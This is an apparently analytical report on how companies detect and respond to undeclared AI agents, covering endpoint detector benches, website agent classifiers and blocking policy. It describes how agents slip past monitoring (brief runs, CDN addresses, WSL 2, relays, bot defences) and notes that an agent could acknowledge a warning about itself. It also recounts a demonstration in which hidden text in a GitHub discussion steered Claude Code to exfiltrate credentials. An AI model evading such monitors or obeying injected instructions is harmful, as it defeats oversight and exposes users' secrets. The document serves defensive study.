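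Separate products may also share a source. Okta gets its list of agents on computers from CrowdStrike's sensor, and Astrix can read from it too. If Harbour Travel bought all three products and each listed Claude Code on the same laptop, the three listings might come from a single observation.

### The credential or the computer

Companies that sell login security tend to recommend finding agents through their logins. When Okta (2026) launched its discovery product in February, its head of AI security, Harish Peri, said that agents "don't operate at the network, endpoint, or device layer". (An endpoint is a work computer or similar device.) Peri placed them in the application layer, where they use logins with broad, long-lasting permissions. Astrix calls the identity layer "the definitive record of what an agent can reach" and the most reliable place to cut off unauthorised access.

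CrowdStrike, which sells sensors for computers, disagrees. In September, it described the endpoint as "the only enforcement point with complete execution visibility" (CrowdStrike, 2026). It argues that an agent runs commands and opens files there, so a sensor can connect the user's request to everything the agent did afterwards. In the same announcement, CrowdStrike says it has more endpoints than anyone else and calls this a "structural advantage". CrowdStrike benefits if customers accept that the endpoint matters most, just as Okta benefits if they decide that identity does.

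Okta's statement is wrong about the contract script, which runs on a laptop and reads files from its disk without a separate login. CrowdStrike's claim is wrong about an agent on Salesforce's servers, where a customer can't install a sensor. Identity vendors are best at showing what an agent could reach. For example, a login service can show that an agent has permission to read every contract, even if it has opened only three. A sensor on the computer gives better evidence of what the agent has done, including with files that need no separate login.

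The companies' products look for agents in more places than their slogans suggest. Okta now takes endpoint data from CrowdStrike and plans to collect its own through Okta Verify, its sign-in app. It also advertises browser, endpoint and network detection of shadow agents. Astrix uses data from sensors on computers as well as logins. In March, CrowdStrike announced tools for finding agents in browsers, clouds and purchased software. A company should probably start looking where its employees build agents, which means their laptops if most of the builders are developers who keep scripts there.

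### Agents in other companies' software

Neither approach works well for an agent built into purchased software. Suppose the supplier of Harbour Travel's customer-service system adds an agent that answers complaints and changes bookings, and a routine update switches it on. The agent runs on the supplier's servers and uses data the supplier already holds. It needs no program on a laptop, no connection from the office to a model provider and no new access grant. Its code is in the supplier's repository, and its cost may be part of the subscription.

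The supplier operates the agent, so Harbour Travel's own registration process might never have caught it. The best evidence is likely to be in the supplier's administration pages, if the supplier has chosen to show agents there. CrowdStrike's tools cover agents in some large products, including Microsoft Copilot, Salesforce Agentforce and ChatGPT Enterprise, but Harbour Travel may have to ask smaller suppliers about their agents.

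Even large suppliers may set conditions on scanning their software for agents. MuleSoft's scanner for Microsoft 365 Copilot works only if the customer has an Agent 365 licence. Its scanner for ServiceNow, which makes software for managing company services, works only if ServiceNow's AI governance feature is switched on. A customer may have to buy another licence to list the agents in software it already pays for.

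Such a list still comes from the supplier, so it isn't independent evidence. Harbour Travel could instead look for effects, such as bookings that change at three in the morning under the supplier's system account. This pattern would show that software made the changes, but an ordinary automated rule could leave the same record. A contract can also require the supplier to give notice before it switches on an agent. The notice would be another declaration, but the contract would give the supplier a reason to make it.

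Agents that run wholly in a provider's cloud are somewhat easier to find if they need data from the company. For instance, GitHub's cloud coding agent edits files and runs tests on remote machines, so it leaves no program running on the developer's laptop, but its proposed changes appear in the company's repository. Canale and Soulis leave such agents out of their detector's scope because they run remotely.

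Now suppose the analyst no longer wants to leave the laptop open and moves the contract checker to a personal account on Zapier, an online service for automating tasks. The agent stops leaving traces on the laptop, but it now needs a grant or key to fetch contracts from the company's file store. If the analyst approves a grant in a managed browser, Okta's plugin can record it. If the analyst approves it on a home computer, the plugin won't record it, although the file store's own log may show an outside service reading contracts every night.

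kenhuangus suggests that network monitoring can also reveal agents on automation platforms through their traffic to model providers. That works only if the traffic crosses a network the company monitors, and here it goes from Zapier straight to the model. Zapier could identify the account, but it would have to agree to help.

The analyst could also avoid the grant by downloading the contracts and uploading them by hand from home. The file store would then record an employee downloading files they are allowed to read.

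## How reliably undeclared agents can be detected

Evidence of an agent is useful only if someone looks for it before it disappears and can distinguish it from the traces of ordinary software. Few people have measured how often such detection succeeds. In November 2026, Canale and Soulis published a detailed test of detection on a Windows computer, and several university teams have run comparable tests on websites.

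### Nine classes of agent, six layers of evidence

Canale and Soulis sort the evidence on a computer into six layers:

- **Identity:** the program's file name, install path and publisher's signature.
- **Runtime:** its command line, the programs it starts and the code modules it loads.
- **Network:** its connections, and the ports on which it waits for others to connect.
- **Installation:** records of installed programs, extensions and packages.
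- **Configuration:** settings folders, lists of MCP servers, and settings that hold a model's address or key.
- **History:** Windows' own records of which programs have run, and the dates on a tool's history folders.

They also sort agents and related software into nine classes and judge how much evidence each class usually leaves in each layer. The judgements come from building their detector, not from a survey of computers.

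| Class (example) | Identity | Runtime | Network | Installation | Configuration | History |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command-line coding agents (Claude Code) | main | main | main | some | main | main |
| Desktop agents (Claude Desktop) | main | some | main | main | main | main |
| AI code editors (Cursor) | main | some | main | main | main | main |
| Agents inside other editors (GitHub Copilot) | some | some | main | main | main | some |
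| Programs that run models locally (Ollama) | main | main | main | main | main | main |
| Browsers with agents (Perplexity Comet) | main | some | none | main | some | main |
| Frameworks (CrewAI) | none | some | main | main | some | none |
| Home-made agents | none | main | main | none | some | none |
| Supporting software (MCP servers) | some | main | some | some | main | none |

The "none" for browsers' network evidence is a design choice. The detector ignores browser connections because companies usually monitor those at a web gateway.

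Commercial agents leave so much evidence because their installers write records, their publishers sign the programs, and the programs keep settings and past sessions in folders. Someone writing a 60-line script has no reason to set up any of this.

Home-made agents appear mainly in the runtime and network layers, which show only current activity. Evidence in the other four layers can remain after a program stops, but a home-made agent leaves evidence in only one of them, configuration. Even there it does so only sometimes, for example when its author stores a model key as a system setting. A search could therefore find Claude Code a week after its last use, but would normally find the analyst's contract script at Harbour Travel only while the script was running.

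### Behavioural twins

Looking for suspicious behaviour falls short as a way to detect agents, and Canale and Soulis give a short formal argument for why. Security software often catches new viruses this way, and a company might try it on home-made agents because they have no product name to search for.

They describe the footprint of a running program *p* as a pair, *x*(*p*) = (β(*p*), ι(*p*)). The behaviour part, β, covers which kinds of process the program starts, what it does to files, and the number, timing and volume of its connections. The identity part, ι, covers any text that names a particular product or service, such as a publisher, a package or the host at the other end of a connection. Generic names like python.exe count as behaviour because they don't identify a product.

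Programs *a* and *b* are behavioural twins if β(*a*) = β(*b*) but ι(*a*) ≠ ι(*b*). A detector that uses only behaviour gives a program *p* the verdict *g*(β(*p*)), where *g* is a rule or trained model. Twins get the same verdict because *g* receives the same input for both. If *a* is an agent and *b* isn't, the detector must either miss *a* or wrongly flag *b*, however much data *g* is trained on.

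It is easy to make an ordinary automation script that has the same processes and pattern of connections as an agent. For example, a script that contacts a model every five seconds and sends commands to a shell can be changed to contact PyPI, the public index of Python packages, instead of the model.

Canale and Soulis rightly call their statement trivial. Its importance depends on how many ordinary programs are near-twins of an agent. They also describe a limit to it. A language model streams its answer in small pieces, and an agent tends to run its next command when the answer ends. A detector that measured these details might separate real agents from real automation. Their argument doesn't rule this out, but they didn't build such a detector.

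A connection to Anthropic shows that a program uses a model, but not that it is an agent, because a chat program with no tools makes the same connection. The detector's main rule for home-made agents therefore requires both a connection to a known model service and evidence that the program has started a shell or similar program.

### Twelve agents on one workstation

To test this, Canale and Soulis wrote 12 small agents and ran them on the first author's Windows 11 laptop. Most of the agents contacted a real model service every few seconds and sent harmless commands to a shell they kept open. They used invalid keys, so the services refused every request and no model chose an action. The agents imitated the activity a detector would observe, so they can be used to test the detector but not to learn how real agents spend their time.

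The bench also included three AI components that are not agents, such as an MCP server running alone. Another nine programs were benign: three twins that contacted PyPI, the npm package registry and Microsoft Graph, five ordinary developer tasks, and a loop that had inherited an AI-related setting from its user's account. Each program had eight seconds to settle, and the detector then scanned three times in 24 seconds. Canale and Soulis repeated the whole test five times with ordinary user rights and five times as administrator.

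They compared their detector with two behavioural rules. The narrow rule flags an interpreter or similar program, such as Python or Node.js, if it has an encrypted web connection and has started a shell. The broad rule applies the same test to any program. These are the numbers flagged in most of the five runs with ordinary user rights:

| What ran | Narrow rule | Broad rule | Their detector |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
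| 5 agents steadily connected to Anthropic | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 agents using services at shared internet addresses | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 agent using an unlisted relay named in a setting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 agent using a model on the laptop itself | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 agent that connected to Anthropic intermittently | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **All 12 agents** | **9** | **10** | **12** |
| 3 AI components | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 behavioural twins | 3 | 3 | 0 |
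| 5 developer tasks | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 loop with an inherited AI setting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A third comparison, a plain search for known product names, found none of the 12 because none of them was a product.

The detector's perfect score slightly overstates its reliability. It found the agent that used OpenAI in only three of the five runs, and the intermittent agent also in only three. With administrator rights, it found the OpenAI agent every time but never found the intermittent one, for a total of 11 out of 12.

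Canale and Soulis built the twins to match the agents, so the result for the twins was certain in advance. The rules' mistakes with ordinary software are better evidence. Both rules flagged npm install, a command that JavaScript developers use constantly. On the same laptop, the broad rule also flagged the code editor VS Code and Windows Explorer, which many developers have open all day. A company that relied on the broad rule would soon have a long list of Windows users, whether or not they ran agents.

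Canale and Soulis also changed their detector after seeing its results on the bench. The first version wrongly flagged the loop with the inherited setting, and the second missed all four agents at shared addresses. They fixed both problems and acknowledge that those five cases, out of 21 agents and benign programs, are no longer fair tests.

Canale and Soulis checked commercial products differently, by comparing the detector's findings on the laptop with a separate script's list. The two agreed on all nine tools. Three were running, two were installed, three had been removed but had left files behind, and one was absent. An earlier version of the detector had wrongly reported leftovers from GitHub Copilot's command-line agent, which wasn't installed, because the Copilot software in VS Code had begun to use the same folder. The detector's catalogue of 39 tools needs regular updates to avoid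 such mistakes. It had no entry for OpenClaw, which became popular after Canale and Soulis had designed it.

A correct finding that an agent's software is active does not mean that anybody is using it. When run with administrator rights, the detector listed two background services belonging to Claude Desktop and OpenAI's Codex app as active, but both run whether or not anybody uses the application.

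### What a bench this small can't show

Precision is the share of flagged programs that really are agents, and recall is the share of agents that the detector flags. With ordinary user rights, the detector scored 100 per cent on both (95 per cent confidence interval 74 to 100). The narrow rule's precision was 69 per cent (39 to 91) and its recall was 75 per cent (43 to 95). The intervals overlap, and Canale and Soulis say the bench is too small to rank the detectors.

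Precision also depends on which programs the researchers chose. The narrow rule flagged nine agents and four benign programs, three of them twins. Its precision would have been 90 per cent (9 of 10) without the twins, and about 23 per cent (9 of 40) had it flagged thirty twins. Because the same rule could produce any of these figures, none of them predicts its precision on an employee's laptop.

The detector flagged none of the nine benign programs in the test, but that is weak evidence that false alarms are rare. A detector that flags 2 per cent of such programs would still pass all nine about 83 per cent of the time (0.98⁹). With a 2 per cent false-alarm rate, a company scanning a hundred laptops, each running ten such programs, would get about twenty false alarms per scan, and each could interrupt an employee with a notice.

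The bench also does not show how many undeclared agents a typical company has, or what share of them are home-made. Canale and Soulis propose to find out by running a silent trial on employees' computers for a few weeks, after informing the workforce. Such a trial would be more informative than testing another fifty synthetic agents.

### A scan every hour

In tests, the detector scanned within seconds of an agent starting. In normal use, it scans two minutes after someone logs in and then every hour, so it has a good chance of missing an agent that runs only briefly. When Canale and Soulis ran an agent for five seconds and scanned after it had exited, they found nothing.

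Suppose the contract script runs for two minutes at a random time each working day. An hourly scan would have a 2 in 60 chance of catching it on any given day, so the first detection would take 30 working days on average, or six weeks. If the script ran for only five seconds a day, the chance would be 1 in 720, and the first detection would take nearly three years on average.

If the script runs on a schedule, the odds of detecting it can be much better or much worse, because it may coincide with every scan or with none. Canale and Soulis's intermittent agent called the model every ten seconds and closed the connection five seconds later. The detector found it only if the third scan started before the agent closed its connection about 26 seconds into each run. This timing, rather than administrator rights, explains why the agent was found in some sets of runs and not others.

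To remove that effect, they scanned the same agent 40 times at random intervals. It had a connection open during 18 of the scans, and the detector reported it in 15 of the 40, or 38 per cent (confidence interval 23 to 54). If an agent works like this all day and eight hourly scans are independent, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.625⁸, or about 2 per cent. At the low end of the confidence interval, it would be 12 per cent. A company would probably find the agent within a day or two, though it would underestimate how much the agent was used.

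That calculation holds only for services with their own internet addresses, such as Anthropic's. OpenAI, Mistral, Groq and the reseller OpenRouter use content delivery networks whose addresses also serve unrelated websites, so the detector has to rely on the domain names that Windows has recently looked up. Windows keeps each name for a few minutes at most, and an agent that keeps its connection open does not need to look the name up again.

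Canale and Soulis measured the effect by leaving one agent connected to each of the four services for six minutes and scanning every 15 seconds. Over three repetitions, the detector identified the service in 168 of 288 scans (58 per cent), but never after 295 seconds. OpenAI was the hardest to identify: one repetition gave 55 seconds of correct results, another gave ten, and the last gave none. An hourly scan would therefore usually miss an agent that had been connected to one of these services for some time, even though the bench result for this group was four out of four.

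This also biases any totals. The same script is easier to find if it uses Anthropic's models than if it uses OpenAI's. If Harbour Travel's scans found twenty home-made agents, fifteen of them using Anthropic's models, the company shouldn't conclude that its employees prefer Anthropic.

The detector missed two agents for reasons unrelated to timing. One sent its requests through a relay that was not in the catalogue. The other ran inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs within Windows and keeps its own list of processes and connections.

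Continuous recording would help with brief runs and forgotten names. Sysmon, Microsoft's logging tool, can record every program that starts, every connection it makes and every name it looks up. A company could search these logs for a program that looked up a model service and then started a shell. Canale and Soulis describe this rule but didn't test it. The rule would still need a list of model services, and the company would have to store and process a lot of logs. A company that already collects them should probably try this before it installs another scanner.

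### Patterns in encrypted traffic

Someone who can observe an encrypted connection, such as an internet provider or another user of the same Wi-Fi, can measure the size and timing of its traffic without decrypting it. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) presents AgentPrint, a method that uses these patterns to infer which agent service a person is using.

Canale and Soulis report that AgentPrint identifies the agent behind a traffic sample with an F1 score of 0.866. The F1 score combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) and has a maximum of 1. This score suggests that timing and volume carry a good deal of information, which is consistent with the limit on the twin argument.

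However, AgentPrint solves a different problem from Harbour Travel's. It tries to recognise agent services from a set that the observer normally chooses in advance, and that set won't include a script that one analyst wrote last week. It also distinguishes agent services from one another, whereas an inventory needs to distinguish an agent from other software, such as a backup program. A match is only probable, and like a web gateway, the method doesn't name the program and misses laptops used at home.

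Privacy is another objection. Canale and Soulis cite other research that infers the topics of people's conversations with language models from encrypted traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* describes its method as an attack on users, and employees might reasonably see it the same way if their employer used it.

### Telling agents from people on a website

A website can't scan its visitors' computers, so it looks for undeclared agents using the network details of each request, what the browser reports about itself, and what the visitor does on the page. The AI Agent Index found that some agents' requests look like ordinary Chrome traffic, so a site often has to rely on finer details.

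In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) built test sites with common defences, including CAPTCHAs and Cloudflare's free tools, and sent six web agents to them. OpenClaw got past every defence, and so did Claude for Chrome with one of its two models. Yet the sites had received enough information to recognise all six agents. By combining details of the network connection, the request and the browser, the researchers could tell the agents from people and from one another.

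Agents running on a user's own computer were harder to recognise from network traffic alone, because they use that person's internet address and their encrypted connections look like an ordinary browser's. The human visits in Fayolle and colleagues' test came from only two laptops, so the comparison covers a narrow range of the browsers people use.

Many existing detectors have only two labels, human and bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four such detectors and gave them 1,025 sessions in which Claude controlled Chrome. Three each labelled 30 to 39 per cent of the sessions human, and the fourth labelled all of them bots. The researchers then added a third label for agents and trained new detectors on some of the sessions. The new detectors recognised every agent session in the test data.

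That perfect score covers one agent using one automation tool, Playwright. Choudhary and colleagues had expected agents to be detectable by their pauses while the model processes each step, but the detectors did just as well without the features designed to capture those pauses. They had learned to recognise how Playwright produces clicks and scrolling. An ordinary script that used Playwright in the same way might well be labelled an agent, which would be the twin problem again. The experiment couldn't test for this because the researchers generated its bot data from statistical distributions instead of recording real scripts.

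A site that welcomes agents but doesn't want thousands of junk submissions needs to tell agents from scripts. Xu and Li (2026), in *Proof-of-Agentness*, tried to distinguish people, simple bots and agents by how they used web pages, and report an average accuracy of 95.8 per cent across four classifiers. Their study had twelve human participants, and they present the result as a reason for further work.

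### Two near-perfect classifiers

Two larger studies tried to identify which agent was visiting. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a site where visitors booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) used seven pages with small tests, such as a button that appears only when the pointer is over a panel. Both teams recorded visits by agents and people, then trained classifiers based on decision trees to identify the visitor.

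| | Wang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agents | 7, with 1,000 sessions each | 6, with 30 sessions each |
| People | 56 students, 546 sessions | 30 people |
| Other visitors | None | 3 traditional crawlers, 30 sessions each |
| Test data | One fifth of the sessions | Each session in turn, with others from the same agent in training |
| Without behaviour on the page | F1 of 0.82 from browser details | Accuracy of 77 per cent from encryption details, 82 from request headers, 86 from timing |
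| Behaviour on the page alone | F1 of 0.999 | Accuracy of 100 per cent |
| Everything combined | F1 of 1.000 | Accuracy of 100 per cent |

In both studies, typing, scrolling and mouse movements distinguished agents that had the same or nearly the same technical details. On the same Mac, OpenAI's Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome sent Wang and colleagues' site identical browser details. Kang and colleagues found that the agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had nearly identical network details. Their classifier never correctly identified Google's agent from encryption details or request headers alone, but always did from behaviour.

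Near-perfect scores could mean that the classifiers learned features of the test sites rather than of the agents. Wang and colleagues checked this by training on two of their tasks and testing on the third. The F1 score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, depending on the task. An agent that is recognisable when booking flights may behave quite differently in a forum.

With browser details added, the score on the unfamiliar task stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. I would discount that result because the browser details mostly reflected the computers used in the experiment. The local agents ran on the researchers' machines, while the students used their own computers. A customer's agent runs on the customer's laptop, so its browser details may match the customer's.

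Kang and colleagues' experiment has similar problems. One of their behavioural features records which pages a visitor opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last test in all 30 runs. That helps identify them on this site but wouldn't help on a shopping site. All 30 people also used a laptop belonging to the researchers. When the team removed the features most closely tied to a visitor's equipment, the F1 score for recognising people from encryption details fell from 0.97 to 0.84. The combined classifier remained perfect because it still had the behavioural features.

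Both classifiers also need time. Wang and colleagues' behaviour-only version stopped improving after about three minutes, by which time most agents had finished the task. The combined version took about one minute. Kang and colleagues' combined classifier reached an F1 score of just over 0.6 after three requests. An agent that reads one page and leaves is therefore hard for a website to detect, just as the five-second script is hard for an hourly scan to detect.

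Small human samples leave the rate of false alarms uncertain here too. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 per cent of people would still classify all 30 of Kang and colleagues' participants correctly about 74 per cent of the time. If a busy online shop had 100,000 visits a day, 2,000 of them by agents, a classifier that caught 95 per cent of the agents and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the people would flag 1,900 agents and 980 people. If the shop turned away every flagged visitor, about a third of those turned away would be human customers.

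In both experiments, each session was either all human or all agent, but in practice someone might log in, choose a hotel and then let an agent in the same browser fill in the form.

### Agents outside the training data

Neither study tested its classifier on an agent missing from the training data. Wang and colleagues state that FP-Agent isn't designed to identify new agents. It gives every visitor one of eight labels, seven for specific agents and one for "human". A site that blocks all agents would still block a new agent mislabeled as Browser Use, but would admit one labeled "human". Choudhary and colleagues' two-label detectors had no agents in their training data, and three of the four mistook agents for humans in roughly a third of cases.

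Wang and colleagues suggest that the broad difference between agents and people may hold for new agents, even if the differences between products don't. This is plausible because all seven agents they studied typed and used the mouse in ways that people don't. They have published their data, so anyone could test this by training a classifier on six of the agents and trying it on the seventh.

But even a familiar agent's behavior can change. ChatGPT Agent pasted text into forms in Wang and colleagues' study, while OpenAI's agent typed it one character at a time in Kang and colleagues' study. The two teams used different sites and probably different versions of the agent, so both findings may be right, but a classifier trained to recognize pasting could have trouble with an agent that types. Kang and colleagues expect their classifier to become less accurate as agents change, but they didn't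 test it on later versions.

Wang and colleagues also tested Cloudflare's free controls against their seven agents. The controls fully blocked only Manus, which Cloudflare lists as a verified bot, so they probably relied on Manus identifying itself. The other six agents finished their tasks. The comparison favors FP-Agent, which was trained on the same agents and the same site, while the free controls are aimed largely at crawlers. Cloudflare's paid products may do better.

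In the simple model from earlier, *q* was the share of sites that catch an undeclared agent. If most sites have defences like these free controls, *q* is close to zero for the agents in this test, and their operators would benefit from declaring them only if nearly every site admitted declared agents.

Even when a classifier identifies the right product, the site learns little that it can record in an inventory. If the classifier labels 500 visits "Browser Use", they could come from one person's agent or from 500 different companies, and the label doesn't show whom to contact about any of them.

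## What can be done about an agent once it is found

Suppose one of Harbour Travel's hourly scans catches the contract script while it is running. The security team now knows that a Python program on one laptop is connected to Anthropic and has opened a command shell. It doesn't know what the program is for, whether the author's manager agreed to it, or whether it has done any harm. Companies divide the power to respond differently, but a sensible arrangement, from mildest to most forceful, would be:

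| Response | Immediate effect | Who should authorise it | What they should know first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Notify the user | The author sees a notice and can carry on | Management, after telling staff about the scans | The program is probably an agent, and nobody has approved it |
| Alert a security analyst | A colleague examines the evidence | The security team | Something looks like an agent |
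| Enrol the agent in the registry | The agent gets an entry, and perhaps an identity | The registry's administrators | It is an agent; its owner and purpose, if the entry gives it access |
| Restrict its credential | The agent loses access to one system | Whoever runs that system | Which credential it uses, and what else depends on it |
| Block the program | The program stops on every computer the rule covers | Device administrators, under a company policy | Exactly which program it is, and who needs it |
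| Isolate the computer | The laptop loses its network connection | Whoever leads the response to security incidents | Harm is happening or about to happen |

### A notice with no close button

The detector built by Canale and Soulis shows a notice when it has reasonably strong evidence that an unapproved agent is running, is installed or was recently used. Files left behind by a removed program don't trigger it. The notice lists the user's AI tools, marks the approved ones, and links to the company's policy and a contact address. It has no close button, and its only button doesn't work until the user ticks a box. The notice returns after every hourly scan until the agent is gone.

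The detector also records which version of the text the user accepted. That record is weak evidence that the user accepted it, because any program running under the user's account can create such a record. A coding agent normally runs under that account, so it could in principle acknowledge the notice about itself.

Mistaken notices are quick to dismiss, but they become a nuisance when they appear every hour. Canale and Soulis expect a detector that interrupts every software build to lose its users' trust within a day. The silent trial they propose would also give a company time to finish its list of approved tools before anyone sees a notice.

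A false alert to a security analyst wastes a few minutes and doesn't interrupt the employee. To make alerts more selective, Shteinberg (2026), in *The next frontier in endpoint security*, suggests a rule for Microsoft's Defender that raises an alert only when a new agent has a risky configuration and runs on a device tied to a privileged account. Defender also maps what each agent could reach, which can help analysts decide which alerts to investigate first. In one of Shteinberg's examples, ChatGPT's desktop app has no cloud permissions of its own but can use an Amazon account with access to stored files and an encryption key.

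The analyst's best next step for the contract script is probably to phone its author. A five-minute call could establish what the script is for and who owns it, which the scan could not.

### Enrolled by a sensor

In September, CrowdStrike demonstrated software that adds agents to a registry without a human creating the record. According to *Most security teams don't know how many AI agents they're running* (Columbus, 2026), the software, Falcon Guardian, detected an engineer's Claude agent and registered it with CrowdStrike's identity service. This was a vendor's demonstration on stage, so it doesn't show how often the software would register the wrong program.

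Automatic enrolment lets an administrator revoke the agent's access without locking out the engineer. The Entra identities that Microsoft gives to agents on other vendors' platforms allow the same.

The new entry is in the operator's registry, but it is still a discovered record. The sensor wrote it from what it observed, and nobody at the company has vouched for it.

Microsoft says Defender records a local agent's name, version and process, the device and user, when Defender first detected it, whether it approves its own actions, and any MCP servers it is set up to use. Software can observe all of this, but not why the engineer runs the agent or who will answer for it. The logged-in user may only be testing a colleague's work. If the engineer's manager confirms the purpose and accepts ownership, the operator has declared those two fields, while the rest still depend on the sensor.

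Software can fill in the owner field too, just as Entra automatically transfers sponsorship. *What's New in Agent 365* (Pozin and Baroudi, 2026) describes a similar rule for agents that already have no owner, starting with those built in Microsoft's Agent Builder. An owner assigned automatically hasn't vouched for the agent either.

Automatic enrolment can also defeat the controls that rely on the registry. If a registry entry is enough to satisfy a default-deny rule, enrolling every agent the sensor finds allows them all. It also undermines reconciliation. If a company has 300 registered agents and its sensor finds 200 others, automatic enrolment leaves it with 500 registered agents and no undeclared ones, although nobody has reviewed the 200.

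Harbour Travel could avoid both problems by marking such entries "found, not reviewed", giving them no access and counting them separately. Microsoft already has a review step for agents that employees ask to publish. According to Pozin and Baroudi, an administrator checks the agent's abilities, permissions and data access, then publishes or rejects it. A discovered agent needs the same review, which is harder because the agent is already running.

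### Credentials, programs and whole computers

Harbour Travel has no credential it can restrict for the contract script, because the model key belongs to the script's author. If the author later connects the script to the company's file store, an administrator could revoke that access grant without affecting the author's own login, although a token already issued might keep working for a while.

Microsoft is also previewing a blunter method, in which Intune marks a device with an unapproved agent as noncompliant and Entra then blocks the device from company data (Burgerhout, 2026, *Microsoft Ignite 2026*). Companies already treat computers with outdated operating systems or missing encryption this way. The employee loses access along with the agent, so a false alarm disrupts work almost as much as isolating the laptop would.

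To block a program, administrators need a reliable way to recognise it. Microsoft started with OpenClaw. Once an administrator turns on detection and chooses to block it, Intune sends a policy to every managed Windows device. Microsoft says this can take between 15 minutes and 8 hours. This is too slow for an emergency. Microsoft (2026) called these "coarse grain controls" in a reply to a customer. By November its software could find 60 types of local agent on Windows, and administrators could restrict unapproved ones, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026).

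CrowdStrike's control is closer to default deny. Administrators list the approved agents and the software blocks any others, according to SC Media's *CrowdStrike unveils Falcon Guardian to secure AI agents*. But CrowdStrike (2026) says the control applies to "supported AI agent types", which presumably excludes a home-made script. Harbour Travel could stop the contract script by blocking Python, though that would also stop every other Python program on the laptop.

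Network rules are less disruptive. Microsoft offers controls that limit local agents to approved web destinations. But like the web gateway, a rule based only on destination can't distinguish the contract script from an approved copy of Claude Code.

Security software can also block a single action and let the agent keep running. Defender does this for Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent through hooks, which are points where outside software can inspect what an agent is doing. Microsoft says Defender checks the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each result afterwards for malicious instructions hidden in the text. Defender can't do this for the contract script, which has no hooks. Microsoft advises customers to begin in audit mode, in which Defender raises an alert but lets the action continue, and to start blocking only after they have checked Defender's accuracy.

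Isolating a computer stops its user from doing most of their work, so a company needs stronger grounds than the presence of an undeclared agent, such as evidence that customer records are leaving the company. Isolation restricts the computer's network connection but doesn't stop its programs, so an agent using a model on the laptop could go on deleting files. Columbus reports that in July, VentureBeat's tracker of 116 companies found that 18 per cent isolated their riskiest agents. That figure is for isolating agents, which a company can often do without disconnecting anyone's laptop.

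### The dispute over blocking

Canale and Soulis give three reasons for informing users and never blocking:

- A company that blocks agents it can't see pushes people towards personal devices and web pages, where it can see even less.
- Most people who run undeclared agents mean well and may not know that a policy exists.
- Other tools can already refuse to run a program or connect to a website, and a detector is more useful if it supplies them with evidence.

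Their evidence for the first reason is indirect. They cite a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 61 per cent had avoided revealing their use of AI, and a model of workplace AI use in which prohibition left almost as much risk as the baseline policy. The survey does not show that blocking makes people hide more of their AI use. A company could test this by blocking an agent in some offices and only sending notices in others, then comparing how much company data goes to personal accounts.

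The first reason is also a weaker argument against Microsoft's block, which administrators apply after turning on detection. They would still see attempts to install OpenClaw on managed laptops, but not an employee who gave up and used it at home.

Canale and Soulis also present a model that gives a company reason to want more than a notice. It follows the number of unapproved tools, *X*, from month *t* to the next, including scripts and automations that agents have built:

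*X*ₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ + σφ)*X*ₜ + ρ*A*ₜ

*A* is the number of employees with an unapproved agent, and each creates ρ tools a month. A share δ of the tools disappears each month because the company retires them or people abandon them. A share φ of the tools is agentic, and each of those creates σ more tools a month. If σφ is greater than δ, the number of tools grows exponentially.

Canale and Soulis illustrate the model with ρ at 0.5 and σφ at 0.1. If 5 per cent of tools disappear each month (δ = 0.05), the existing stock grows by 5 per cent a month even before employees add to it. Raising δ to 15 per cent stops this compounding growth, but if everyone uses an agent, the total still settles at ten tools per employee (0.5 ÷ 0.05). They chose these values to show how the model behaves, and they know of no measurement of σ. A notice raises δ only if people respond by removing their agents, and Canale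 and Soulis haven't tested how many do.

The main argument for blocking agents is that they can do harm quickly. Microsoft argues that an agent with too many permissions can overshare data or misuse a tool within seconds. CrowdStrike says that governance alone "can't stop an agent already in motion". Both companies sell software that blocks agents.

Columbus describes two controlled demonstrations that CrowdStrike gave at its September conference to support its argument. In one, an engineer's Claude Code agent followed a link to a GitHub discussion, where hidden text instructed it to load a skill (a set of instructions for the agent) and send out the engineer's Amazon credentials. CrowdStrike's sensor blocked the transfer, and a search found 12 agents that had used the same skill. In the other, Claude Code installed a plugin that stole credentials every time the agent used a tool. CrowdStrike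 said its sensor caught that too.

A vendor chose both attacks and ran its own product against them, so the demonstrations don't show how many other attacks would succeed or how often the sensor would block legitimate work. They do show a case where a notice wouldn't help, because the engineer hadn't broken any policy and the credentials would have been stolen before anyone finished reading the notice.

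However, both demonstrations involve stopping a harmful action rather than banning an undeclared agent. The same attack could hijack an agent that has a complete registry entry and an attentive owner. Canale and Soulis don't object to blocking by other tools, so they could accept CrowdStrike's sensor and still oppose a ban on every unlisted agent.

Andrew Obadiaru, the security chief of the penetration-testing company Cobalt, told Columbus that a company should identify its agents and map their permissions before it chooses tools to control them. That order makes sense for deciding which agents to allow, but a company can block credential theft before it finishes its inventory.

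The better policy is to block clearly harmful actions, whoever registered the agent, and to start with a notice or a conversation when the only problem is that the agent is missing from the inventory. Banning a product makes sense if the company has judged it too risky and can offer an alternative, because people will probably look for their own if it doesn't.

### When most alerts are wrong

How far a company can act on an alert alone depends on how often alerts are right, which depends on how common undeclared agents are. Suppose a company has 10,000 computers and a detector that catches 90 per cent of those with an undeclared agent and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for a whole company.

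| | 5% of computers have an undeclared agent | 0.5% have one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers with an undeclared agent | 500 | 50 |
| Correct alerts | 450 | 45 |
| Clean computers | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| False alerts | 190 | 199 |
| All alerts | 640 | 244 |
| Share of alerts that are right | 70% | 18% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. Nearly all the computers are clean at both companies, so the number of false alerts hardly changes, but the second company has far fewer agents to find.

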